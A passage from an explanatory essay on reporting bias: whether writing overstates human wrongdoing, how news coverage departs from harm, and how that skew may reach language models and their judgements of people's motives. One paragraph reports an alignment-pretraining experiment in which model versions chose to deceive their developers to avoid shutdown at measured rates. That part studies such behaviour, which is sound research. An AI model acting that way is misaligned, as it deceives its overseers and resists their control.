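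The data also contain a small dark figure. Participants admitted up to 439 immoral acts of their own, which is the number left after subtracting the 1,360 they suffered, witnessed or learned about from the total. That is more than two and a half times the 165 they reported suffering. Some of the 439 may be incomplete replies of other kinds, and some were probably lapses of self-discipline that hurt nobody else. But others may have been lies or small thefts that the victims never noticed, and even asking victims directly will not reveal those.

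Participants who had done something moral earlier in the day were more likely than average to do something immoral later, so the group did not divide neatly into good people and bad ones.

### The belief that people are getting worse

Many people think that others behave badly, and worse than they used to. In *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert found this belief in surveys from at least 60 countries, going back at least 70 years. They also looked at surveys that had asked the same questions about people's current behaviour year after year, such as whether others had treated the respondent with respect the day before. The answers hardly changed, though they should have got worse if morals had been falling for decades.

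Mastroianni and Gilbert's explanation combines two biases. People hear more about bad acts than good ones, as Hofmann's participants did, so the present looks bad. But the feelings attached to bad memories fade faster than those attached to good ones, so the past looks better than it did at the time. The first bias alone wouldn't create a sense of decline, because someone who read equally grim newspapers in 1980 and 2020 should think both years were equally bad. The explanation predicts that people will see less decline among those they know well, and in the years before they were born. Mastroianni and Gilbert confirmed both predictions.

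Steady answers may hide changing standards. In a 2018 study led by David Levari, Gilbert and colleagues found that when unethical research proposals become rarer, people start to reject proposals they would previously have accepted. Steady answers could therefore hide an improvement if respondents in 2020 expected more respect than those in 1970, or a decline if they expected less. Another difficulty is that the share of Americans who say most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, though trust is a belief about others and may reflect what people read.

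Their evidence against a steep moral decline is therefore stronger than their evidence that nothing has changed. It also doesn't show how much wrongdoing there is, since people can be wrong about the trend whether their society is decent or cruel.

### Conduct that these studies don't catch

The studies of actual behaviour mostly concern small acts, in public or among friends, in places at peace. Hofmann's study covered a wider range of acts, but it was far too small to measure serious violence. Its 13,240 replies each covered one hour, which adds up to about three years of one person's daytime. The American victim survey's estimate of 6.7 million violent crimes in 2024 is about one for every 43 people aged 12 or over. Even if all of those crimes happened between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., the study would have needed to be about 14 times as large for us to expect one victim in it.

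Abuse at home is even harder to observe. About 23% of the acts that Hofmann's participants performed, received or saw took place in their own homes, and these were no more likely to be immoral than acts elsewhere. This doesn't show that homes are safe, because a man who beats his wife is unlikely to describe it in a survey on his phone, and she may be afraid to report it if he checks her phone. Victim surveys are better evidence on such violence, though they have faults too.

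These studies support only part of the case that the written record overstates wrongdoing. They show that people help each other every few minutes and often don't cheat when they have the chance, and almost none of this gets written down. But they contain no usable count of rapes, torture or massacres, so they can't show that writers give those acts too much space.

Findings about peacetime behaviour also can't be assumed to hold in wartime. In 1942 the German authorities sent Reserve Police Battalion 101, mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg, to occupied Poland, where they shot tens of thousands of Jews. The historian Christopher Browning called his book about them *Ordinary Men* because little in their earlier lives had marked them out as killers. Someone who observed how they treated their neighbours or handled lost property in the 1920s would probably not have predicted what they later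 did under orders.

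## Whether to count acts, wrongdoers or harm

Reserve Police Battalion 101 had about 500 men, out of a German population of about 80 million. By Browning's minimum estimate, they shot 38,000 people, more than the number of homicides in the United States in 2023. Someone can call the battalion a negligible exception when counting wrongdoers, but not when counting harm. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the battalion and still disagree about whether histories of the war give such men too much space.

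Much of the dispute about the written record arises because people don't say what they are counting. Gandhi counted quarrels and nations, and thought that most quarrels were settled peacefully and most nations were at peace. A critic who replies that one war can kill millions is counting deaths instead, so both may be right.

### Acts

If we count acts, grave wrongs are a tiny share of what people do. The American victim survey's rate for 2024 was one violent crime for every 43 people aged 12 or over. If we assume that each person in that age group has ten dealings with others a day, such as buying a coffee or answering a colleague, roughly one dealing in 157,000 is a violent crime. A writer who gave violent crime one sentence in every 10,000 about how people treat each other would still over-represent it more than fifteenfold.

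So for violence, it follows almost automatically that the record overstates wrongdoing, even if writers have only a slight preference for bad news. The same isn't true of small wrongs. If people tell one lie a day, in line with some of the lower estimates, then one dealing in ten contains a lie, and hardly any kind of writing mentions lies that often.

It is also unclear what counts as one act. A planter who held a woman in slavery for 30 years may have committed one long wrong, or a new one on each of about 11,000 days. A general who orders a siege gives one order, but thousands of soldiers carry it out every day for months. The choice of how to count can change the number of wrong acts a thousandfold, though the victims' suffering is the same.

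### Wrongdoers

Counting people gives a different result again, because some people commit far more wrongs than others. Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013), in *The 1% of the population accountable for 63% of all violent crime*, followed everyone born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980 who still lived there at 15, nearly 2.4 million people. Between 1973 and 2004, Swedish courts convicted 3.9% of them of at least one violent crime. People with three or more such convictions, one of whom had 80, made up 1.0% of the group and accounted for 63.2% of the 234,383 convictions.

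A reader who saw a court report for every conviction, and assumed that each was about a different person, would conclude that 9.8% of the population are violent criminals, two and a half times the true share. If he noticed the repeated names, he would avoid that mistake but might still think the typical violent offender has at least three convictions, because most of the reports concern such people. In fact, 74% of the offenders had only one or two. Readers of hostile posts on Reddit can be misled in the same way, and a few prolific liars can make lying look more widespread than it is.

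The headline figure is less extreme than it sounds. Only 3.9% of the population had any violent conviction, so the 1% who received 63% of the convictions were about a quarter of all violent offenders. Violent crime was also not confined to a very small group. Men made up 89% of the offenders, so if about half the population studied was male, some 7% of the men had a violent conviction. The lifetime share may be higher, because the youngest were only 24 when the study ended.

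Convictions are also an imperfect guide to who commits the acts. Falk and colleagues left out sexual offences and first-generation immigrants, and they counted threats as well as killings. Police who know a man's record may suspect him sooner, which would make violence look more concentrated among a few people than it is. On the other hand, a man may beat his wife for ten years and be convicted once or never.

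WHO's survey estimate of 840 million victims suggests that a larger group commits violence against women. If each perpetrator attacked three women on average, there would be at least 280 million perpetrators. Three is only a guess, and some of these perpetrators will have died, but the true average would have to be far higher for "a few bad men" to be a good description.

### Harm

A few wrongs can cause more harm than nearly all the others combined. Falk and colleagues cite WHO figures of half a million homicides worldwide in 2000, almost twice the number of deaths in wars that year. But the Second World War killed something like 70 million people, as many as 140 years of homicides at the 2000 rate. Not all those deaths were wrongs, since many people think it was right to fight Nazi Germany, but a large share were deliberate killings of civilians and prisoners.

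Slavery also involved far fewer wrongdoers than victims. The American census of 1860 counted about 394,000 slaveholders, a little over 1% of the population, and nearly four million enslaved people, about one person in eight. Very little was written per victim. In the 1930s the Federal Writers' Project interviewed more than 2,300 formerly enslaved people, or about one for every 1,700 people enslaved in 1860. Earlier memoirs and court records provide more accounts, but most victims left none of their own.

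The best measurement of how far news coverage can diverge from the amount of harm comes from natural disasters. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) checked whether the main American networks' evening news had mentioned each of 5,212 disasters between 1968 and 2002. In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the same day that a teenager near Atlanta shot and wounded six schoolmates. The networks covered the shooting extensively and ignored the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, they had covered an Indian storm that killed 250.

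Eisensee and Strömberg estimated how many people must die in each type of disaster for it to have the same chance of getting any coverage, after allowing for the number of people affected, the country and the date.

| Type of disaster | Deaths needed for each death in a volcanic eruption |
|---|---|
| Earthquake | 2 |
| Fire | 12 |
| Storm | 280 |
| Flood | 674 |
| Epidemic | 1,696 |
| Drought | 2,395 |
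| Food shortage | 38,920 |

They did the same for regions, this time allowing for the type of disaster. For each death in a European disaster, it took 3 in South and Central America, 43 in Asia, 45 in Africa and 91 in the Pacific to get an equal chance of coverage.

The ratio of 38,920 for food shortages comes from a model in which multiplying the deaths by ten raises the chance of coverage by about 14 percentage points, and an eruption starts 64 points ahead of a food shortage. A food shortage therefore needs between four and five tenfold increases in deaths to catch up, which puts the ratio close to 40,000. If the estimate for food shortages were off by ten points, which is its standard error, the ratio would change about fivefold. Only 38 of the disasters were food shortages. The finding that the networks neglected food shortages is well supported, since they covered about 3% of them and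 30% of eruptions, but 38,920 is only a rough estimate.

The study covered natural disasters, which aren't wrongs, and deliberately left out man-made emergencies such as wars, so it shows how coverage departs from harm but can't show whether the news reports too much or too little wrongdoing. Fetzer and Garg (2025) analysed 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. They also found that foreign coverage favours some kinds of disaster, including earthquakes and wildfires, but that it is strongly related to the number of deaths.

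### Coverage per death in two wars

Wars are more relevant to the question, because people cause the deaths. The Peace Research Institute Oslo put battle-related deaths in 2022 at about 100,200 in the war in northern Ethiopia and 81,500 in Ukraine. Dragomir and Marks (2025) collected 78,667 English-language articles about ten crises, mostly from Western news outlets, for their *Humanitarian Crisis Coverage Report*. Ukraine averaged 19.4 articles a day, 20 times as many as Ethiopia.

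| War | Battle-related deaths, 2022 | Articles a day | Articles in a year at that rate | Articles per 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ethiopia | 100,200 | 0.97 | 354 | 3.5 |
| Ukraine | 81,500 | 19.4 | 7,081 | 87 |

A death in Ukraine received about 25 times as much coverage as a death in Ethiopia. Ethiopia had 55% of the deaths in the two wars and about 5% of the articles, so within this pair its representation ratio by harm is roughly 0.09.

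Counted by acts, the same 354 articles over-represent killing. Ethiopia has about 120 million people. If each has ten dealings with others a day, there was about one war death for every 4.4 million dealings. To cover what Ethiopians did that year in proportion, the same outlets would have had to publish another 1.5 billion articles about Ethiopians treating each other in other ways. So a reader of these outlets could have greatly overestimated how violently Ethiopians usually behave and greatly underestimated how many had died.

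The factor of 25 is rough. The coverage averages aren't for 2022 alone, and Ethiopia's may include quieter months after the November 2022 ceasefire. But interest in Ukraine also fell over time, so its average probably understates the coverage in 2022. Battle-related deaths include soldiers, whose deaths aren't all wrongs, and leave out famine. Berlinski, in *Making sense of the Tigray war*, cites a research estimate of 500,000 Ethiopian deaths, including those from famine. With that toll, two years of coverage at the same rate would come to about 1.4 articles per 1,000 deaths.

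A comparison of New York Times headlines suggests that Ethiopia isn't a special case. In *Headlines and front lines*, Brito Ruiz and Bachman found 546 headlines about the Yemen war's effects on civilians over more than seven and a half years. The newspaper ran twice that number about Ukraine within nine months, or about 20 times as many per month.

Some published ratios are much larger and deserve less trust. Vision of Humanity's *Global Peace Index 2025* (2025) gives a median of 1,663 articles per civilian death in high-income countries in 2023 and 17.4 in low-income countries, a gap of nearly a hundredfold. But 1,663 is also Israel's figure, so Israel is probably the median high-income country, and the Gaza war began that year. The highest figure, 14,269 for Russia, appears to be the number of articles about conflict involving Russia divided by civilian deaths inside Russia, although most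 of the civilians killed in Russia's war against Ukraine died in Ukraine.

The same analysis puts Ethiopia at 0.7 articles per civilian death. It attributes this partly to editors' lack of interest and partly to the Ethiopian government, which cut off internet and telephone lines and kept journalists out of Tigray. Low coverage per death can therefore result from concealment as well as neglect.

### What each count is for

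Frequency matters most for predicting what somebody will do next. A traveller deciding whether to ask a stranger for directions needs to know how such requests usually turn out, and the history of the slave trade won't help him. If he wants to know about a particular person, he needs counts of people. In the Swedish data, 3.9% of the population had a violent conviction, but 44% of those with one went on to get a second, and 68% of those with three got a fourth. Applying the 68% to strangers would greatly exaggerate the danger they pose.

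Even for prediction, though, frequency isn't always enough. A government that asks how often its neighbour has invaded may find that it happened on two days in a century, and still be sensible to keep an army. Rare acts matter to planning in proportion to the damage they do:

**expected harm = chance of the act × harm if it happens**

There is a strong case for counting harm when judging what humanity has done. Counting acts gives a massacre no more weight than an insult if each is one act, and counting wrongdoers gives a dictator no more weight than a shoplifter. Victims have good reason to object to both methods, because it is little comfort to someone starving in a siege that most other people are behaving well.

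Harm depends on power as well as wickedness. A mediocre official with an army can do more harm than a cruel man with a club, and because populations have grown, the same vices can now hurt more people. Anyone who judges humanity by harm should also count benefits on the same scale. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before a vaccination campaign ended it, and the deaths that campaign prevented should be counted alongside the deaths people have caused.

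A more basic objection is that none of these counts records intention, which a moral verdict requires. A lorry driver whose brakes fail without warning may kill five people, while a poisoner whose victim recovers kills nobody. When Battalion 101 reached the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942, its commander offered to excuse men who didn't feel able to shoot, and only about a dozen of the 500 accepted at first. The battalion killed about 1,500 people there. The toll could have been the same if the commander had threatened to execute anyone who refused, but we would judge the men differently.

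Responsibility is hard to divide too. If we split 38,000 deaths among 500 men, each is responsible for 76. That share shrinks if we add the officers who planned the killings and the clerks who organised them, but no one becomes less guilty because more people helped. If we instead charge every man with all the deaths, the total comes to 19 million, 500 times the number who died. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that makes a thousand victims' pain imperceptibly worse. The victims end up in agony. Parfit thought each torturer still acts wrongly because of what they do together, but if we counted only acts that are harmful on their own, we would count none of theirs.

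Writers can also report harm and leave out who was responsible. Brito Ruiz and Bachman found that 36% of 50 New York Times headlines about specific attacks by the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen named Saudi Arabia or the coalition as responsible, while 88% of headlines about Russian attacks in Ukraine named Russia. One headline from 2018 read "Yemen Strike Hits Wedding and Kills More Than 20". A reader who saw only that headline could have thought that Yemeni rebels were responsible.

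## How a skew in text could reach a language model

Someone who reads about a strike on a wedding in Yemen has probably also been to peaceful weddings, whereas a language model starts with almost nothing but text. If writers mention murders far more often than hugs, the model's training material will have the same imbalance, but the model may still give an accurate answer about how common murder is. The imbalance can grow or shrink depending on which text the developers choose, what the model learns from it, how they train the model afterwards and what a user asks.

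### What pretraining rewards

During pretraining, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. (Strictly speaking, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The training program checks which word did come next and adjusts the model to make that word a little more likely in that place. The penalty for each word is:

**loss = −log(probability the model gave to the word that came next)**

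Over a large body of text, a language model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If writers continue "a cup of tea with" with "milk" 60% of the time, the best prediction gives "milk" a probability of 60%, however many people actually take milk.

In the invented population of 1,000 acts, 2% were wrong, but wrong acts made up 51% of the mentions. Suppose a model has to predict whether the next act mentioned in that text is wrong. If it gives a probability of 51%, its average loss is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If it gives 2%, the true share of acts, its average loss is about 2.0. Pretraining would therefore push a model that started with the correct base rate towards the skewed one.

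However, real text includes not only reports of single acts but also crime statistics, victim surveys and articles complaining that the news exaggerates crime. To predict the next word in a statistical bulletin, a model has to give a high probability to the published figure, so the same training that teaches it how often people write about murder can also teach it how often murder happens.

### Stories and statistics

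Suppose a training text contains 1,000 stories about a death, and the cause is murder in 400 of them. It also contains 50 passages that give the share of deaths that are murders. Of these, 45 give the correct figure, which is 1% in this example, and the other five give 10%.

| Beginning of a passage | How the training text continues | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "The man upstairs was dead. The cause was" | Murder in 400 of 1,000 cases | 40% for murder |
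| "The share of deaths that are murders is" | "1%" in 45 of 50 cases | 90% for "1%" |

If a user asks this model for a hundred short stories about a death, about 40 will involve a murder. If asked for the statistic, the model will still give the correct figure nine times out of ten. Both results match the text, so the model's accuracy on the statistic is not evidence of whether its stories are skewed, or vice versa.

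Many questions fall in between. If a man writes that his neighbour hasn't answered the door for two days and asks what might have happened, the answer could resemble a thriller or a doctor's advice, depending partly on how he words the question. A model that has learned from articles on media bias could also correct for the over-reporting of murder, but a request for a story gives it no reason to do so.

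Statistics also help only where somebody has collected them. Homicide has good official figures, and rape has survey estimates that vary a lot with the questionnaire. Nobody publishes a count of kept promises, so a model learns about everyday honesty mostly from stories, passing remarks and a few studies. It may therefore estimate the frequency of murder better than that of small lies, even though writers greatly exaggerate murder and mostly ignore small lies.

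### Early models and rare events

Gordon and Van Durme found their skew by counting words. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated the comparison with three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used American statistics to estimate how often people do or experience certain things in a lifetime, from breathing (23,040 times a day) to being murdered (one death in 229). They had the models complete phrases such as "The person is", then compared the scores for each action with its estimated frequency and with word counts from a large collection of web text.

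Some of their figures for murder appear below. The last column divides the score for being murdered by the score for eating.

| Source | Murder's share of all the actions | Murders for each act of eating |
|---|---|---|
| Real life | Less than a billionth of 1% | One for about 20 million meals |
| Word counts | 3.0% | 2.4 |
| BERT | 5.2% | 2.0 |
| RoBERTa | 7.9% | 7.2 |
| GPT-2 | 0.13% | 0.9 |

Shwartz and Choi concluded that the models amplify the bias in their training text. Across all the actions combined, the models' scores were further from reality than the word counts were. On a standard measure of distance between two distributions, where 0 means identical, the word counts scored 2.94 and the models scored between 3.08 and 3.77.

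The evidence of amplification is weaker for murder alone. BERT and RoBERTa gave murder a larger share than the word counts did, but GPT-2 gave it a much smaller one. Relative to eating, only RoBERTa exaggerated murder more than the word counts did, but all three models were far from the real proportion. Even GPT-2, the closest by this comparison, gave being murdered and eating nearly equal shares.

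The method exaggerates some of this error. Shwartz and Choi treated "killed" as a synonym of "murdered", so sentences about car crashes and wars raised the score for murder. "The person is" also sounds like the start of a news report or a police message. Hardly anyone writes "The person is eating", because a writer who knows that someone is eating usually knows who it is. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that a model's scores aren't frequencies. They tested how the models complete sentences, and didn't ask them how common murder is.

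They also had models continue short descriptions of everyday events, including one about a man who had received a parking ticket. Of the nine continuations they print, two have him arrested, and only one says plainly that he had to pay for the ticket. These illustrations don't measure how often models do this, but they show how a preference for eventful outcomes could make ordinary life look more criminal.

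### Larger models and the colour of bananas

The next tests concerned colour, because researchers can easily check what colour things are. In Google Books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana", since a writer has little reason to mention that a banana is yellow. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate the usual colours of 521 common objects and compared their ratings with the answers of several small language models. The models' answers were closer to the skewed word counts than to people's ratings.

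That result didn't hold for larger models. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) used the same objects to test models with up to 540 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The largest model in the earlier comparison had about 1.5 billion. Choosing the colour that appears most often beside an object in Google Books gives the right answer for 36.3% of the objects, and the small models did about as well. PaLM, the largest model, got 64.9% right overall and 80.8% for objects with a single usual colour, such as carrots.

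PaLM reached those scores only when the prompt began with five solved examples. Without examples, it got 42.6% of all the objects right, not much better than the word counts. The parameters were the same in both cases, so the model must have had information about colours that it didn't use when given the question alone. A model may therefore give a skewed answer even if it has learned something more accurate.

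Liu and colleagues didn't establish how the larger models overcame the skew. They suggest that these models may have learned how people use words such as "most". Writers mention green bananas often, but they rarely claim that most bananas are green. Someone who relied only on general statements would get the colour right, even though such statements are scarce. The larger models may instead have memorised longer passages that happen to give the right colour.

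If the explanation about "most" is correct, it could apply to wrongdoing too. Many sentences describe particular murderers, but few writers claim that most people are murderers. But general statements about smaller wrongs are much less reliable. Everyone agrees on the colour of a carrot, while people confidently say both that most people are decent and that most people would cheat if they could get away with it. A model that learned from general statements would pick up those disagreements, along with errors such as the belief that crime is always rising.

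### Likely, unlikely and impossible events

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) used a different test in *Event knowledge in large language models*. They gave five models pairs of sentences, one describing an ordinary event and the other a strange one, and recorded which sentence each model rated as more probable. When the strange event was impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher", the models rated the ordinary one as more probable in 93 to 98% of pairs. When it was merely unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny", they did so in only 74 to 84% of pairs, compared with 95% for people. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but even one with 30 billion parameters did worse than people.

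Reporting bias would explain this pattern. If writers over-report unusual events, a boy tutoring his nanny may appear in text almost as often as a nanny tutoring a boy, while a laptop buying a teacher hardly appears at all. Kauf and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation and didn't test it. Their other results suggest that part of the problem has a different cause. The models' scores depended heavily on which words a sentence contained, so a sentence with common words could score well even if the event it described made little sense.

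A few of the test sentences describe crime. In a small set of 38 pairs, which included "The cop is arresting the criminal" and its reverse, people were always right and the models were right in 79 to 89% of cases. People also found it somewhat more plausible that an impersonator conned an inspector than that an inspector conned an impersonator, but only two of the five models ranked the two versions the same way. These sentences test whether a model's output reflects who usually does what to whom, not how often such acts occur.

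The newest model in any of these experiments dates from 2023, so their error rates are weak evidence about the models people use now. More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, the 2026 study of captioned pictures, found that more data doesn't fill some gaps, but those gaps concerned reasoning about space, time, negation and counting, not how people treat each other. The whistleblower experiment from the same year does concern moral conduct, but its model had further training after pretraining, so the experiment can't show what pretraining alone had taught.

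Researchers could test for a skew directly by asking a base model, before any further training, how many people steal from shops, and then having the same model write a hundred stories about a shop assistant's day. They could compare both results with surveys of shoplifting. They would also need to include something that writers under-report, such as customers handing back excess change, because a test limited to crimes can't show how the model represents crime relative to honesty.

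### What goes into the training text

The skew also depends on what kinds of text a model learns from. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text by topic and by format, with 24 categories for each. The text came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and programs removed junk and duplicates before the sorting. Large language models then labelled a sample of the pages, and a much smaller model trained on those labels sorted the rest.

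Crime and law made up 3.1% of the text in this collection, less than sport and fitness at 7.3%. News articles made up 9.0% and personal blogs 22.9%. Even if every newspaper over-reported homicide as heavily as the New York Times does, that skew would affect less than a tenth of the collection.

Removing duplicates from training text may already reduce the skew a little. If 200 sites carry the same agency report of a murder, a program that deletes exact copies keeps only one. But if 200 reporters each describe the murder in their own words, the program keeps all 200 reports.

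Developers then often apply a quality filter, a program that scores every page so that they can keep only the highest-scoring ones. Wettig and colleagues compared two filters, keeping about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens with each. FineWeb-Edu scores pages by educational value. DCLM-fasttext favours pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, an earlier chatbot model.

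| Type of page | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and law (topic) | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

Both filters probably change the picture of people that a model gets, though neither scores pages by how people behave in them. DCLM-fasttext cuts news articles by more than half, which should reduce the number of crime reports. It also increases comment sections by half and nearly triples creative writing, which may add more insults and fictional murders. Both filters remove most product pages, which are among the most cheerful writing on the web. FineWeb-Edu more than triples academic writing, the kind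 most likely to include base rates.

The choice of test also matters. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mix of topics that would give the best scores on particular tests. For MMLU, a test of general and specialist knowledge, the search raised crime and law to 5.7% of the text. For HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it lowered the share to 2.1%. A developer could nearly double the amount of text about crime and law, or cut it by a third, just by trying to improve a test score.

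These percentages don't measure how much of the text describes wrongdoing. Each page is labeled only by its most prominent topic, and the label for crime also covers law, so a guide to writing a will might count while a blog post about an unfaithful husband might not. If 60% of the pages on crime and law described a wrong, and 5% of all other pages did, such pages would make up about 6.7% of the text, and nearly three quarters of them would be outside crime and law. A filter that cut crime and law from 3.1% to 2.2% and changed nothing else would then lower the total only to 6.2%.

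A filter can also change which pages cover a topic without changing the topic's share of the collection. For example, court judgments could replace tabloid stories while the percentage of pages on crime stays the same. When Wettig and colleagues copied only the mix of topics and formats that the DCLM-fasttext filter produces, and picked pages at random within that mix, they got 35% of the filter's improvement in test scores. Much of the rest presumably came from which pages the filter picked.

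### What later training changes

Most people who use a chatbot never see the base model, the text predictor that pretraining produces. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it on example conversations, then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. The assistant may learn to give a statistic when someone asks about crime, to avoid insulting groups of people and to decline requests for very violent stories.

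Post-training could override the skew, so that the model no longer associates strangers with murder in any setting. Or it could only hide the skew, so that the model answers direct questions about human nature carefully but still follows the frequencies in its training text when it writes a thriller or guesses why a colleague was late. A user who asked only whether most people are honest couldn't tell which had happened.

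The best evidence here that pretraining stories can affect a model's later behaviour comes from experiments with stories about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the same general web text. Each version faced thousands of choices between an action that served its developers' aims and one that didn't, such as deceiving the developers to avoid a shutdown. The version with ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Adding invented documents about badly behaved AI systems, about 1% of the training text, raised that to 51%, while adding the same amount about well-behaved ones lowered it to 9%. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with good examples still chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 34% for the version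 with ordinary text. The harm from bad examples is less certain, because it disappeared on questions about scenarios that the added documents hadn't covered, and after post-training the version with bad examples did better than the one with ordinary text. The experiments show that changing the share of one kind of story can change how a model behaves, but those stories were about AI. A model that copies the AI systems in its training text won't necessarily think worse of humans after training on many stories about human criminals.

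Fine-tuning an assistant for a new purpose could also bring back a skew that post-training had hidden. Tice and colleagues cite work from 2025 by Ji and others, who found that language models resist further training and tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining. To find out whether this applies to a model's picture of people, researchers would have to ask the base model, the assistant and the fine-tuned version the same questions about people.

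## What language models say about people

Several results suggest that language models take a favourable view of people, even though they learned about them from crime reports, war histories and online arguments. When researchers ask chatbots why somebody acted as he did, or how generous people are in an experiment, the answers tend to be kinder than human judgements or than people's actual behaviour. Evidence that models portray people more darkly comes mainly from other tasks, such as retelling stories and making images, and from websites where AI agents write to one another.

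### A whistleblower's motives

The most detailed evidence on motives comes from *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, by Xiaoyan Wu and Fan Shi. In their main scenario, Dr Schmitt bills an insurer for treatment that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either tells nobody or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, to the authorities or to a national newspaper. Respondents rate twelve statements about Dr Bauer's motives from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The statements cover duty, concern for others, self-interest, and a wish to harm or humiliate.

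The human ratings came from earlier studies with 125 and 742 participants. Wu and Shi gave the same statements to the version of Gemma 4 12B further trained to follow instructions, and had it answer as 200 invented respondents for each version of the story. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, the model rated his concern for others about one point higher than people did and his self-interest about one point lower. Whatever he did, it rated his wish to harm roughly half a point to one point lower than people did.

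When Dr Bauer kept quiet, though, the model gave him less credit for duty and concern for others than people did. Its favourable rating of a man who had done something good therefore doesn't show that it rates people in general highly.

Wu and Shi found the same pattern as Gemma's in four Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1), and their earlier work had found it in GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 8B. All nine rated the whistleblower who reported as more concerned for others, less self-interested and less malicious than people did. The gap varied a lot, from 0.08 to 2.35 points for malice, so some of these models rated malice almost as high as people did in some versions of the story.

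### Internal readings and stated ratings

A low rating for malice could mean that the model's internal state contains little sign of malice. It could also mean that post-training taught the model not to express a suspicion that is still there. To find out which, Wu and Shi took two measurements at the point where the model was about to answer. The stated rating is an average over the possible answers:

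**stated rating = sum of (each digit from 1 to 6 × the model's probability for that digit)**

A model that gives 50% to "2" and 50% to "3" therefore has a stated rating of 2.5.

The internal reading comes from a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model. Wu and Shi found the weights for each motive using descriptions of 70 everyday events, each in four versions that differed only in the sentence explaining why the person acted. They put both measurements on the same scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite. They treated self-interest as the opposite of concern for others, and a wish to harm as the opposite of duty.

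These are the results when Dr Bauer went to the authorities:

| Motive | Internal reading | Stated rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For self-interest and the wish to harm, the differences between the stated rating and the internal reading are within the margin of error, so there is no clear sign of a hidden suspicion. For duty and concern for others, the stated rating is far above the internal reading. The model even rated Dr Bauer's sense of duty higher than that of people explicitly described as acting from duty.

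A probe might miss malice that the model represents in some other way. As a check, Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave Dr Bauer a reason to resent Dr Schmitt. The probe's reading for malice rose by 0.24 and the model's stated rating by 0.20, so the probe detects at least some malice that a text only implies. Directly changing the model's internal state could also raise its stated rating for malice to the human level. This brought the rating for self-interest close to the human rating too, but pushed the rating for concern for others further above the human one. No single change reproduced the whole human pattern.

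In its free-text answers, Gemma also rarely attributed malice unless the story gave a reason for it. In the story about Stephan, who works for an insurance company, about one person in ten named a wish to harm or embarrass his colleagues, and Gemma almost never did. When a sentence gave Stephan a grudge, Gemma named such a wish in 55 to 93% of its answers. With an equally long sentence about his moving an armchair, it did so in 0 to 7%.

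Part of the free-text gap may come from comparing many people with one model. The 201 participants wrote one answer each, while Gemma wrote 100 answers to every version of the story. If a model nearly always gives the most likely answer, it will hardly ever mention a motive that occurs to one person in ten. When Stephan stayed silent, 81% of people and 100% of Gemma's answers named self-interest, which fits this explanation. But it doesn't explain why only 35% of Gemma's answers named duty when Stephan reported within the company or to the regulator, compared with 72 to 74% of people.

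Nobody yet knows why the model's ratings are so charitable. Wu and Shi also tested the base model, but its ratings hardly distinguished texts that stated a motive from texts that stated the opposite. Its ratings for the two kinds of text were about half a point apart, compared with about two and a half points for the version with further training, so comparing the two models' ratings was uninformative. The base model's internal readings for malice were no higher than the further-trained model's, which is weak evidence against the idea that pretraining produced a tendency to see malice and later training removed it.

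The human ratings also can't be taken as the truth about motives, because Dr Bauer is fictional and there is no fact about why he acted. If negativity bias leads people to see spite where there is none, a more charitable model could be closer to the truth about real whistleblowers.

### Predictions and actual behaviour

Economic games don't have this problem, because they record what people did. In the dictator game, a participant receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. For *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) collected the instructions for 108 such experiments from 12 countries. They gave each set to GPT-4, then one of the most advanced models, and asked it to estimate how 1,000 people in the country where the experiment took place would choose.

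In the 94 standard games, people gave away 30.6% of the money on average and GPT-4 predicted 42.4%. It guessed too high in 74 of the 94. For 41 experiments, Capraro and colleagues could also compare how often people made particular choices:

| Choice | People | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Give half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Give everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 underestimated fair splits as well as selfishness. Its main error was to expect far too many people to give everything away.

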